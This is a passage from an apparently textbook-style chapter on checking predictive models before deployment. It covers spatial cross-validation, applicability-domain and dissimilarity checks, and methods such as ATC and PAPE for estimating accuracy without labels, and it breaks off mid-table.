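The longest debate about how to split data is about maps. Ecologists measure something at scattered places, fit a model that predicts it from satellite images and climate records, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. With random folds, most test points have close neighbours in the training data, and nearby places tend to be similar, which is called spatial autocorrelation.

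Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how much this can matter. They used forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in central Africa to calculate the biomass of squares of land 1 km across, then fitted a random forest to predict it from nine satellite and 27 environmental variables. R-squared here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. It was 0.53 with ten random folds, but 0.14 when they grouped the squares into 44 geographical clusters and held out each cluster in turn. The typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, barely better than the 82 they got by predicting the training average everywhere.

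They then tested one square at a time, removing all training squares within a certain distance of it. With nothing removed, the R-squared was about 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and to almost zero beyond 100 km. Removing neighbours might also have removed every training square with a similar climate and made the test unfairly hard, so they used only test squares whose input values stayed within the range of the remaining training data.

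A second model, which had only the squares' coordinates as inputs, did about as well at every distance. The satellite and climate variables seemed to be useful mostly because they indicated location, and Ploton and colleagues could predict a square's location from them to within about 25 km. Coordinates alone also did nearly as well as the original model for a published world map of soil worms, with an R-squared of 0.80 compared with 0.86. This reliance on location might explain why two well-known maps of tropical biomass, both with good validation scores, show opposite patterns across central Africa.

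Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that spatial folds don't measure a map's accuracy, which is its average error over all of its cells. Many of those cells may lie close to a training point, and a model that predicts them well by copying nearby training values is still accurate there. Spatial folds test the model only far from its training data. They also remove whole environments from training, so the model has to extrapolate more than it would when filling in the map.

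To test this, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 samples of 500 cells under each of three sampling plans, fitted a random forest to each sample, and compared the estimated error with the true error over the whole map. Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates when the cells came from a regular grid or a simple random draw, but were too optimistic when the cells were clustered. Spatial folds were too pessimistic under all three plans. The method that removes nearby training points severely overestimated the error.

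Two features of the experiment probably affected the size of these gaps, but neither affects the theoretical argument. The researchers removed all training points within 350 km of each test cell, which is about a quarter of the study area when the cell is near the middle. The "true" biomass also came from a model that used images from the same satellite instrument as some of the 28 inputs, so those inputs may predict it better than they would predict real biomass.

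Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches*, defended spatial folds by arguing that judging a model differs from judging a map. People often need to know how a model will do on independent data without a representative sample to test it on. In simulations of 100 landscapes, spatial folds generally gave better estimates than random ones, especially when they held out groups of neighbouring points and also removed the training points around them. Wadoux and colleagues had already objected that nobody had defined how validating a model differs from validating its map, and that Ploton and colleagues had in practice reported the accuracy of a map.

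The two experiments are more compatible than the titles suggest. The African inventories form dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random folds too optimistic for data clustered in this way. The R-squared of 0.53 is therefore probably too high for the map as a whole, while the 0.14 could be too low because some of the map lies close to inventory plots. Ploton and colleagues did show that their model had little predictive power 100 km from the nearest plot, which matters more than the map's average accuracy to anyone who wants to use the model there.

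The split may matter less if the aim is only to choose between models. *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025) reports that spatial folds raised the error of one air-pollution model by 30% but did not change the overall conclusions about which models did better. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) compares models that predict non-return rates in census tracts. Between two closely matched models, one had the lower error with random folds (3.90 points against 3.92) and the other with spatial folds (5.05 against 5.09). The paper treats the rise of about one point from random to spatial folds as a measure of how much each model depends on neighbouring tracts.

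### The case for a probability sample

Wadoux and colleagues recommend collecting new test cases by probability sampling, a random draw in which every cell of the map has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Suppose a map has a million cells and surveyors visit 500 of them, drawn at random. Each cell of the finished map has a fixed squared error. Because every cell is equally likely to be drawn, the average squared error over the 500 differs from the average over the million only by chance. This holds even if neighbouring cells have similar errors or some test cells lie next to training points, because the random draw makes the selections independent. If surveyors visit mountain cells at half the rate of the others, they can count each sampled mountain cell twice in the average.

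Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), who take the other side, accept in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* that only a probability sample from the prediction area gives an unbiased estimate of a map's accuracy, and that every form of cross-validation is a proxy for it.

But a probability sample requires labels from the deployment setting, and often nobody can collect them. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* describes the usual obstacles. Countries survey their forests by different rules and mostly restrict access to the results, so map-makers test against whatever measurements they can find. This can distort published accuracy figures. *Loss of tropical moist broadleaf forest*, a study of African biomass, reports an R-squared of 0.70 against field plots and 0.85 against measurements from aircraft, but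 warns that the higher figure may be too optimistic because the test sites lie close to the training data. *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin* used ten geographical clusters as folds for its map, much as Ploton and colleagues had done.

### Matching the distances

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer argue that both camps chose their folds by looking only at the training data. The right difficulty for the test depends on where people will use the model. If most of the map lies within 5 km of a training point, most of the test points should too. If most of it lies 200 km away, the test points should be about that far from the points used for training. Filling small gaps between training points and predicting for a new region are two ends of a continuum, and most maps fall in between.

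The method they recommend is k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *kNNDM CV* as a faster version of a method they had published two years earlier. On 4,000 strongly clustered points, it cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

1. For each place where the model will make a prediction, measure the distance to the nearest training point.
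2. For each training point, measure the distance to the nearest other training point. If a statistical test does not find these distances shorter than the ones from step 1, the training points are not clustered relative to the map, so use random folds and stop.
3. Otherwise, sort the training points into clusters by location and combine the clusters into folds, putting neighbouring clusters into different folds. Do this for 100 different numbers of clusters. A few large clusters leave long distances between test and training points, while many small ones come close to random folds.
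4. For each of these candidates, measure the distance from every held-out point to the nearest point in the other folds.
5. Keep the candidate whose distances best match those from step 1, and calculate the error over all of its held-out predictions together.

The measure of fit in step 5 is the Wasserstein statistic,

*W* = ∫ | *G*<sub>test</sub>(*r*) − *G*<sub>deploy</sub>(*r*) | d*r*,

where *G*(*r*) is the share of points that have a training point within distance *r*. With equally long lists of distances, *W* is the average difference between them after sorting. Suppose four deployment locations lie 2, 5, 9 and 16 km from the nearest training point. Random folds put four held-out points at 1, 1, 2 and 4 km, so the differences are 1, 4, 7 and 12 km and *W* is 6 km. Clustered folds put them at 3, 5, 8 and 14 km, which makes *W* 1 km, so the method picks the clustered folds.

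Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues simulated five arrangements of training points on the Iberian Peninsula, and matched folds gave reasonably reliable estimates of accuracy for all of them. *W* accounted for 60% to 73% of the variation in how far an estimate was from the true value, depending on the measure of accuracy. In a second simulation, covering Europe, it accounted for only 28%, and matched folds overestimated accuracy when the training points were strongly clustered. Geographical distance only approximates how much a place differs from the training data, and the approximation seems to be worse over a whole continent.

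In 2026, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer repeated the Amazon experiment 100 times with each of four sampling designs: points spread at random, points that missed some areas, clustered points, and points confined to one region while the model predicted for another. Matched folds gave reliable estimates for the first three designs. For the new region, matched folds, random folds and spatial blocks all gave estimates that were too optimistic. Long distances between folds did not make the test hard enough, because the new region had conditions unlike those in the training data. The estimates came closer to the true error when they counted only the area of applicability, the part of the map similar enough to the training data.

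### When distance is not enough

Folds can match the distances from training data expected in deployment but still test the model in a different mix of environments. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) simulated surveys that favoured one end of an environmental gradient along which the outcome became harder to predict. Matching distances removed the bias in the error estimate when the survey points were only clustered, but not when the survey favoured one end of the gradient.

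Their remedy combines a split with the importance weighting described earlier. They hold out one point at a time and remove the training points within a varying radius of it, so that the tests cover many distances from the training data and many environments. They then weight the test errors so that each class of distance and each class of environment has the same share of the total weight as it has of the map. In the simulations, the resulting error estimates were nearly unbiased under all three sampling designs, as were those from a version that estimated the weights with a classifier.

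They also applied it to nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, in Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations stand in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution varies more and is harder to predict. Ordinary cross-validation therefore tests the model mostly on its hardest cases. The weighted estimates of the error were typically 15% to 35% lower than those from random and spatial folds, which therefore appear to have been too pessimistic here. Nobody has measured pollution across the whole country to confirm this. The effective sample size was also only 63, so a small number of mostly rural stations largely determine the result.

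Nowosad's talk *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* (2026) summarizes the procedure in three steps: defining where people will use the model, building folds that reflect that area, and weighting the errors by how common each condition is there. The same sequence works for data split by hospital or year. The held-out cases should differ from the training cases in the same ways, and by the same amounts, as deployment cases will differ from the full source data.

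No split can reproduce a difference that the source data do not contain. The developers of the maternal-risk model could have held out each of their Asian datasets in turn. A large drop in performance from one Asian dataset to another would have been a good reason not to use the model in Nigeria without local testing. They would have learned much less from a small drop, because none of the datasets contained a Nigerian patient or a diagnosis made in a Nigerian hospital.

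## Checking whether deployment inputs lie outside the training data

Besides splitting the source data, the assessor needs to check whether the deployment inputs go beyond what those data cover. This takes no labels.

### Ranges and combinations

The simplest check records the lowest and highest training value of each variable and flags any new case with a value outside that range. It takes seconds and catches obvious problems, such as a hospital that records blood glucose in different units. A single mistyped training record can widen the range, so it is safer to use the 1st and 99th percentiles as the limits.

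Checking many variables against their training ranges produces false alarms. If a model has 1,000 training cases, a new case from the same source has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the range of any one variable. With 100 unrelated variables, about 18% of such cases will fall outside the range of at least one.

Checking each variable's range also misses new combinations of values. Suppose the training patients are 16 to 44 years old and have systolic blood pressures of 90 to 170, but everyone with a pressure above 150 is over 30. A 17-year-old with a pressure of 160 is within both ranges, although no training patient resembles her. An assessor can look for such cases by dividing each variable into bands and listing the combinations that occur in training. This works for a few variables, but ten variables with five bands each make almost 10 million combinations, so most new patients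 would have a combination that does not occur in training. Checking two variables at a time involves only 1,125 combinations, but misses unusual combinations of three or more.

### The convex hull

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training point. A new case lies inside it if some weighted average of training cases, with no negative weights, matches all its values. The 17-year-old lies outside because any weighted average with a pressure of 160 would have to put at least half its weight on patients with pressures above 150. Those patients are all over 30, so the average age would be at least 23.

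A case can lie inside the hull but far from every training case. Linnenbrink and colleagues point out that when surveyors sample a few areas densely, the gaps between those areas lie inside the hull but pose much the same difficulty as a new region.

### Leverage in regression

Leverage measures how unusual a case is for a linear regression. If *X* is the table of training inputs with an added column of ones, the leverage of a new case *x* is *h* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*. With a single input and *n* training cases, this becomes

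*h* = 1/*n* + (*x* − mean)² / (sum of the squared training deviations from the mean).

If the linear model is correct, the width of its prediction interval is proportional to √(1 + *h*), where *h* is the leverage of the new case. A common rule flags cases with more than three times the average training leverage. For training values of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, the mean is 3, the squared deviations sum to 40 and the average leverage is 0.4, so the cut-off is 1.2. A new value of 11 has a leverage of 1/5 + 64/40 = 1.8, so the rule flags it.

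Leverage does not detect gaps in the training data because it measures distance from the centre of the data. If the training values were 0, 1, 2, 18, 19 and 20, a new value of 10 would have the lowest possible leverage, even though the nearest training value is 8 away. The interval also depends on the linear relationship continuing to hold.

The textbook chapter *When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* describes a linear model that uses the date and earlier ridership at 20 stations to predict how many people enter a Chicago train station each day. The model was fitted to data from 2001 to 2016. Its typical error was 865 people in the last two weeks of August 2016 and 17,200 in the first two weeks of June 2020, during the pandemic. For 1 June 2020 it predicted about 20,100 people, with a 95% interval of 15,900 to 24,300, but the recorded number was 2.

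The interval was about as wide as in 2016. With more than 5,000 training days and about 30 coefficients, average leverage is below 0.01, so a day with ten times the average leverage would widen the interval by less than 5%. The chapter gets better results from a separate check, which combines the stations' figures into nine uncorrelated components and measures how far each day lies from the centre of the training data. All six June days it lists were farther from that centre than at least 99.7% of training days. The cut-off still matters, because a rule that flagged only days beyond the most extreme training day would have missed five of the six.

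### Distance to the nearest training point

Measuring the distance from a deployment input to the nearest training point detects inputs that fall in gaps within the training data, as well as those beyond its edge. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, turned this distance into a dissimilarity index for environmental maps.

1. Subtract the training mean from each variable and divide by its standard deviation *s*, so that units don't matter.
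2. Multiply each variable by a weight *w* for its importance to the model. For a random forest, they used the increase in squared error when they shuffled that variable's values.
3. Measure the distance between any two cases *a* and *b* as *d*(*a*, *b*) = √( Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>² (*a*<sub>j</sub> − *b*<sub>j</sub>)² / *s*<sub>j</sub>² ), summing over the variables *j*.
4. Divide the new case's distance to its nearest training case by the average distance between all pairs of training cases:

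*DI*(*x*) = min<sub>i</sub> *d*(*x*, *x*<sub>i</sub>) / *d*<sub>mean</sub>.

An index of 0 means the case matches a training case on every variable the model uses. In Meyer and Pebesma's main example, the weights ranged from 1.5 to 12, so a difference of one standard deviation in the most important variable counted as much as a difference of eight standard deviations in the least important.

The threshold comes from cross-validation. The assessor calculates the index for each training case using only the training cases in other folds, which shows how dissimilar the test cases were in the cross-validation that produced the model's error estimate. *waywiser* (Mahoney, 2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, defines the threshold as the 75th percentile of these values plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. New cases at or below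 the threshold make up the area of applicability.

The training values are again 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, each in its own fold. Scaling and weighting cancel out when there is only one variable. The ten pairwise distances sum to 38, so their mean is 3.8. The distances to the nearest other training value are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4, and dividing by 3.8 gives 0.26, 0.26, 0.26, 0.53 and 1.05. The 25th percentile is 0.26 and the 75th is 0.53, so the threshold is 0.53 + 1.5 × 0.26 = 0.92.

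| New value | Range and hull | Leverage (cut-off 1.2) | Dissimilarity index (threshold 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Inside | 0.43, passes | 2/3.8 = 0.53, passes |
| 11 | Outside | 1.80, fails | 3/3.8 = 0.79, passes |
| 13 | Outside | 2.70, fails | 5/3.8 = 1.32, fails |

The value 11 passes although it is well beyond the largest training value, because the training data were already sparse near 8 and a step past the edge counts the same as a gap of that size inside the data. For the other training set, 0, 1, 2, 18, 19 and 20, the index rejects the new value of 10, which leverage could not do. Every training value in that set has a neighbour 1 away, so the threshold is only 0.09, and 10 scores 0.71.

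In small samples, the exact rule for setting the threshold can change which cases fail. Meyer and Pebesma describe the threshold as the largest training value left after removing outliers above Mahoney's cutoff. Here that removes 1.05 and makes the threshold 0.53, so 11 fails too. The 2020 preprint of *Predicting into unknown space?* used the 95th percentile, which gives 0.95 here. An assessor should report which rule the software applies and examine cases near the threshold individually.

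### How well the index tracked error

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks. They generated an outcome across Europe from six climate variables, fitted random forests to data from 25 to 100 sampled locations, and compared the predictions with the true values everywhere. The true error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability but was considerably higher outside it.

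The main example used 50 training locations and an outcome between 0 and 1. The typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. Across the map, the correlation between the index and the absolute error was 0.71, or 0.62 when the index was calculated without the importance weights.

The index was much less useful for ranking places inside the area. Meyer and Pebesma used cross-validation results to convert each index value into an expected error, but across the 972 tasks these expected errors explained, on average, only 21% of the variation in the true error. They acknowledge that the simulations also favoured the method, because the outcome depended entirely on variables available to the model. Most large errors therefore came from gaps in the training data. Real data also contain errors from noise and unmeasured causes, which cannot be predicted from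 the distance between inputs.

The area of applicability depends on how the assessor splits the data for cross-validation. When Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters, random folds gave an error of 0.019 and a small area around the clusters. The true error within that area was 0.022. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.036 and a much larger area, within which the true error was 0.046. Quoting the error from random folds for the larger area would therefore understate the true error by more than half.

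Taking the logarithm of a variable leaves a random forest's predictions essentially unchanged but alters all the distances between cases. A single isolated training case can make its surroundings look well covered. Meyer and Pebesma suggest measuring the distance to several neighbours, or the local density of training cases, as possible remedies.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists call the same idea an applicability domain. They use models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, sometimes to avoid testing on animals. In 2004, the OECD's member countries agreed on five principles for validating such models for regulatory use. The third calls for "a defined domain of applicability", so developers have to state which chemicals their model covers, but it does not prescribe a method for deciding this. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), which describes a software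 library for chemists, lists 11 methods, including ranges, convex hulls, leverage and nearest neighbours. Such methods can disagree about the same case, as the table above shows.

Chemists often describe a molecule by a list of the small structural features it contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in either. If one molecule has 40 features, the other has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60 = 0.5.

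*ToxLens* (2026) sorted test molecules into four equal groups by their similarity to the closest training molecule. The average AUROC over the model's toxicity tests rose from 0.77 in the least similar group to 0.86 in the most similar, and the calibration error fell from 0.13 to 0.08. The size of the change varied widely between tests. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 for binding to an oestrogen receptor, but changed only modestly for the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria. Refusing to predict for unfamiliar molecules would make sense for the first test but would discard many useful predictions for the second. *ToxLens* also warns against treating similarity as a rule for individual molecules.

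### The high-dimension objection

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that whether inputs lie inside the convex hull of the training data doesn't indicate how well a model will perform. They cite a theorem about *N* training points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point drawn the same way lies inside the hull approaches 1 if *N* is above 2<sup>d/2</sup>/*d* and 0 if it is below. For 100 dimensions, the formula gives a threshold of about 11 trillion points.

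The problem remains when the hull is drawn around learned features, the numbers a neural network computes from an image before choosing a label. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Using ten of the network's 512 features, chosen at random, they found that 90% of test images were inside the hull of the training images. This fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. Since such models classify images very well, the researchers concluded that extrapolation in this sense is normal and often harmless.

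The argument shows that the convex hull is a poor check, because nearly every image would fall outside it, including new ones from the source setting. But the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the argument doesn't show that models work on unfamiliar inputs.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* by compressing the 128 features of several small image classifiers into a few numbers. Eight numbers, or even four, preserved the accuracy, and most test images were inside the hull in that compressed space. The hull result is open to doubt because Balestriero and colleagues had shown that common compression methods can make points appear inside a hull when they are not.

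In a second result that does not depend on compression, Bonnasse-Gahot found that the network was more likely to label a test image correctly when the image was closer to a training image, measured in the network's own features. When he used both distance and hull membership to predict whether an answer was correct, distance mattered most and the effect of membership was unreliable. The pattern was weaker for some distance measures in the least accurate models. His test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment does not show whether distance still relates to error after a shift to a different setting.

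Distances also tend to grow as variables are added, so a raw distance means little until the assessor runs the same check on held-out source cases. If 5% of those cases exceed the threshold and 30% of the new hospital's patients do, the new hospital has more unusual patients than the number of variables alone would explain. The assessor should treat the flagged patients like any other group missing from the source.

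### Tests on real errors

Young, Van Nuland and colleagues (2026), in *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features*, predicted the number of fungal species in about 12,000 soil samples using features a neural network extracted from satellite data. The 10% of samples with the largest errors accounted for 39.7% of the total error. Measured by the network's features, these samples were 0.83 standard deviations farther from the training data than the rest. They also had an average of 8 other samples within a kilometre, compared with 87 for the rest.

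Those differences are clear, but they are only modestly useful for flagging errors. When Young and colleagues flagged the tenth of samples with the fewest neighbours, they captured about 17% of the total error, 1.67 times the share expected by chance. A perfect method flagging the same number of samples would have captured 39.7%. Most large errors evidently occurred in places that did not look isolated.

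A model's average error over many cases follows distance from the training data more closely than its error on single cases does. *CaliPPer* (2026) studied models that predict which molecules immune receptors bind to, and found that performance fell roughly exponentially with that distance. It fitted this curve to labelled data and used it to predict performance on new datasets, with an average error of 0.07 in one group of tests. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) found that a materials model's errors grew with distance and that its error bars also became less reliable. An assessor who uses error bars to identify bad predictions may therefore find them least reliable for the most unfamiliar inputs.

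A model's learned features can be a very poor guide to whether an input is new if training never required the model to represent what makes it new. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs, for which every possible answer was wrong. A distance computed from the network's features separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

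In larger networks, Li and colleagues found that irrelevant features obscured the useful ones. Keeping only the most informative combinations of features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best combinations differed for each kind of new image, so choosing them required examples of those images. Larger models and more training data did not remove the underlying problem. Distances between the original inputs avoid this problem, but for images they compare pixels, which often have little to do with what a picture shows. Calculating both kinds of distance is therefore worthwhile where possible.

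### When familiarity misleads

Even a perfect measure of distance would leave two kinds of error. The first is passing a familiar input whose label has changed. The check on the Chicago model worked in June 2020 because the pandemic had already emptied the stations, so the earlier ridership figures used as inputs were abnormal too. In the first days of the shutdown, the earlier figures would still have looked ordinary, and the check would have passed predictions that were badly wrong. The same can happen in any concept shift, as in the earlier example of obstetricians who define high risk differently.

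A missing variable can have the same effect. Linnenbrink and colleagues note that if a model lacks an important predictor, a new region may resemble the training data on every variable the model has but follow different relationships. Meyer and Pebesma therefore describe the area of applicability as a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee.

The second error is to reject a novel input that the model handles well. The 2020 preprint illustrates this with a random forest, which gives the same prediction for every value beyond its last training point. The dissimilarity index keeps rising as the input moves away from the training data, but the error can shrink if the true curve bends back towards that constant prediction. Nobody could know that the error had shrunk without labels from that region, so flagging the input is still reasonable. A flag means that the source data provide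 no evidence about the model's accuracy there.

Raising the threshold can reduce the second error, but it also passes more inputs that the model gets wrong. No threshold can remove the first error, because an input identical to a training case has an index of 0 and always passes. Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones requires evidence about the labels, which some methods for monitoring deployed models are designed to supply.

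## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled deployment data

Even if we know that 30% of a new hospital's patients look unlike anyone in the training data, we don't know how many of them the model will misjudge. Several methods estimate this before any labels arrive. Many start from the model's confidence, the probability a classifier gives to the answer it chooses.

### Reading accuracy from confidence

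The simplest method, average confidence, estimates accuracy as the model's mean confidence over the deployment cases. This estimate is correct on average if the model is calibrated in deployment, because answers given with 80% confidence are then right 80% of the time. But Garg and colleagues note that neural networks calibrated on source data usually lose their calibration in a new setting.

Difference of confidence estimates deployment accuracy by subtracting the drop in the model's mean confidence between the source data and deployment from its source accuracy. This allows for a model that was already overconfident on the source data, but it assumes that accuracy and confidence fall by the same number of points.

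Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed, only counts how many cases have a confidence score below a threshold. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out source cases. The assessor sets the threshold so that 100 of the 1,000 cases score below it, to match the 100 errors. If 270 of 1,000 deployment cases score below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 27% and accuracy is 73%.

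The three methods can give quite different accuracy estimates for the same model. If a model had 90% accuracy and 95% mean confidence in the source, and its mean confidence is 84% in deployment, average confidence estimates its deployment accuracy at 84%. Difference of confidence subtracts the 11-point drop in confidence from the source accuracy, which gives 79%.

The 100 source cases below the ATC threshold don't have to be the ones the model got wrong. Perhaps the model was wrong on 60 of them and made its other 40 errors above the threshold. The totals still match, because 40 right answers below the threshold offset the 40 wrong ones above it. In any setting,

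true error rate − ATC's estimate = (share of cases wrong and above the threshold) − (share right and below it).

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy as the share of cases with confidence scores above a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that, in the source data, the number of errors above it equals the number of correct predictions below it. The estimate is accurate in deployment only if these two numbers are still equal there. Suppose 730 of 1,000 deployment cases are above the threshold, so ATC estimates 73% accuracy. Of the 270 cases below it, the model is wrong on 160 and right on 110. If the model also makes 110 errors above the threshold, the estimate is exact. If it makes 200 errors there, its true accuracy is 64%, 9 points below the estimate.

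### How well ATC did

Garg and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on source data, estimated their accuracy on shifted datasets without using the labels, then used the labels to check the estimates. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points for some image tests. The researchers recalibrated every model on source data before estimating accuracy. The version of ATC in the table measures confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities are across all classes.

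| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts such as newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subpopulations | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

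These results made ATC a standard baseline for later research. An error of 0.8 points is small enough for most decisions, but one of 18.3 points could make a poor model look acceptable.

Nonliving-26 groups ImageNet's classes of objects into 26 broad categories. In the hardest test, the model learns each category from some kinds of object and then has to recognise others, as if it had learned "boat" from canoes and ferries and was then shown a submarine. Because the model never trained on the new kinds, it may confidently put them in the wrong category. Each confident mistake adds an error above the threshold with no right answer below it to offset it, which probably explains much of ATC's failure. It can't explain all of it, because the estimation error was already 10.3 points with familiar kinds of object.

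Garg and colleagues also describe a simple artificial case in which ATC works for one kind of shift and overestimates accuracy for another. The version below uses invented numbers. Each patient has a reading that fully determines the label. Readings are spread evenly from 1 to 11 for sick patients and from −11 to −1 for healthy ones. Each patient also has a marker, worth +5 or −5, whose sign matches the label for 80% of source patients. The model adds the reading and the marker, predicts "sick" if the total is positive, and is more confident the farther the total is from zero.

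When the marker matches the label, the model is always right and the total is at least 6 from zero. When it doesn't match, the model is wrong if the reading is within 5 of zero, which is true of 40% of these patients. The marker doesn't match for 20% of source patients, so the error rate in the source is 20% × 40% = 8%. A threshold 2 from zero also puts 8% of source patients below it, namely the non-matching patients whose readings are between 3 and 7 from zero. If the marker matches for only half of deployment patients, the error rate and the share below the threshold both rise to 20%, so ATC's estimate is exactly right.

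Now suppose the marker still matches for 80% of patients, but deployment readings are spread only from 1 to 5 and from −5 to −1. The model is wrong on every patient whose marker doesn't match, so its accuracy is 80%. Only half of those patients fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates 90%. The reading determines the label as before, and every deployment input could have occurred in the source. ATC can therefore fail under covariate shift with full support, where importance weighting would in principle give the right answer.

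### Recalibrating for the new population

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) describes PAPE, a method that combines importance weighting with the model's confidence scores. It handles models that choose between two answers. Three of the paper's four authors work for NannyML, which sells model-monitoring software. PAPE first estimates importance weights for the source cases, then uses the weighted cases to learn how often each score from the original model corresponds to a positive label. This gives probabilities calibrated for the deployment population instead of the source.

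The assessor can also use those probabilities to estimate measures other than accuracy, such as the share of sick patients a model catches. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, and the recalibrated probability of disease averages 60% among the flagged patients and 5% among the others. The expected numbers are 120 correct flags, 80 false alarms, 40 missed cases and 760 correct clearances. The estimated accuracy is 88%, but the model is expected to catch only 120 of 160 sick patients, or 75%.

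PAPE assumes covariate shift and needs source cases similar to the deployment cases. Białek and colleagues proved that the error in estimated accuracy is no larger than the average calibration error of the adjusted probabilities. If those probabilities are off by 3 percentage points on average, the accuracy estimate is off by at most 3 percentage points. But an assessor can't measure that calibration error without deployment labels, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable margin of error.

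They tested PAPE on census data from the 50 American states. For each state and each of five prediction tasks, they trained models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators to data from 2016, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018, for a total of 36,557 batches. They measured estimation error in standard errors, one of which is about 0.9 points for a model with 80% accuracy. PAPE's accuracy estimates were off by 0.99 standard errors on average, compared with 1.05 for importance weighting, 1.58 for ATC and 1.68 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. Chance variation between batches accounts for about 0.8, which left little room for improvement. But each population was from the same state only one or two years later, a much smaller shift than moving a model to another country.

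### Matching the population without density ratios

Estimating how much more common each combination of inputs has become is difficult when there are many inputs. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid this by matching the inputs one at a time. Their method, from researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan, works on tables of data:

1. Divide each input into ten bands, and do the same with the model's output.
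2. Measure what share of deployment cases falls into each band.
3. Find weights for the source cases that reproduce all those shares while staying as close to equal as possible.
4. Calculate the model's weighted error on the source cases.

Each case's weight is proportional to a product of factors, one for each band it falls into. Keeping the weights close to equal prevents a few cases from dominating the estimate. Matching bands captures differences that matching averages would miss. For example, inputs of −1 and 1 have the same average as inputs of −2 and 2, but a rule with a cut-off at 1.5 treats the two sets differently.

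The method can still miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose the shares of women over 35 and women with high blood pressure match those in the source, but in deployment the two groups are mostly the same women. The input bands would match without any weighting. The method could detect the change only through the model's output, and only if the model responds to that combination.

Amoukou and colleagues don't assume covariate shift, but they do assume that some model in the family would do well in both the reweighted source and deployment. This means assuming that λ, the unobservable term in the bound described earlier, is small. They acknowledge that no reweighting method can be expected to work if the two settings are incompatible.

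For their main test, the researchers created 292 shifts by splitting three datasets on one input at a time, for example at the median age. They measured a model's error as the average gap between its predicted probability and the true label, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they grouped the shifts by how much that error had changed, the method's estimates were off by an average of 0.007 to 0.014, depending on the group. Estimates using weights from a classifier that separates source from deployment data were off by 0.015 to 0.028. When the researchers also raised the share of positive labels from 20% in the source to 50% in deployment, the method's estimates were off by 0.031 to 0.064, and those using classifier weights by 0.098 to 0.249.

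Although the method's estimates were good on average, it detected only 76.5% of the cases in which the model had become worse across the 292 shifts. The researchers had moved a tenth of the deployment data in each split into the source data, so none of these shifts involved a group entirely missing from the source data.

### Changed populations and faulty data

Both preceding methods treat a difference in the recorded inputs as a difference between people, but faulty records can also cause it. If users of a music service appear less active, they may have lost interest, or the company's software may have failed to load their activity and filled in zeros. Only the loss of interest would make them more likely to cancel.

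Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, used a model that predicts cancellations to show how much this matters. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs deployment cases with similar source cases and carries over the source labels, and so assumes that the inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted cancellations that are correct with the share of actual cancellations the model catches.

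| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
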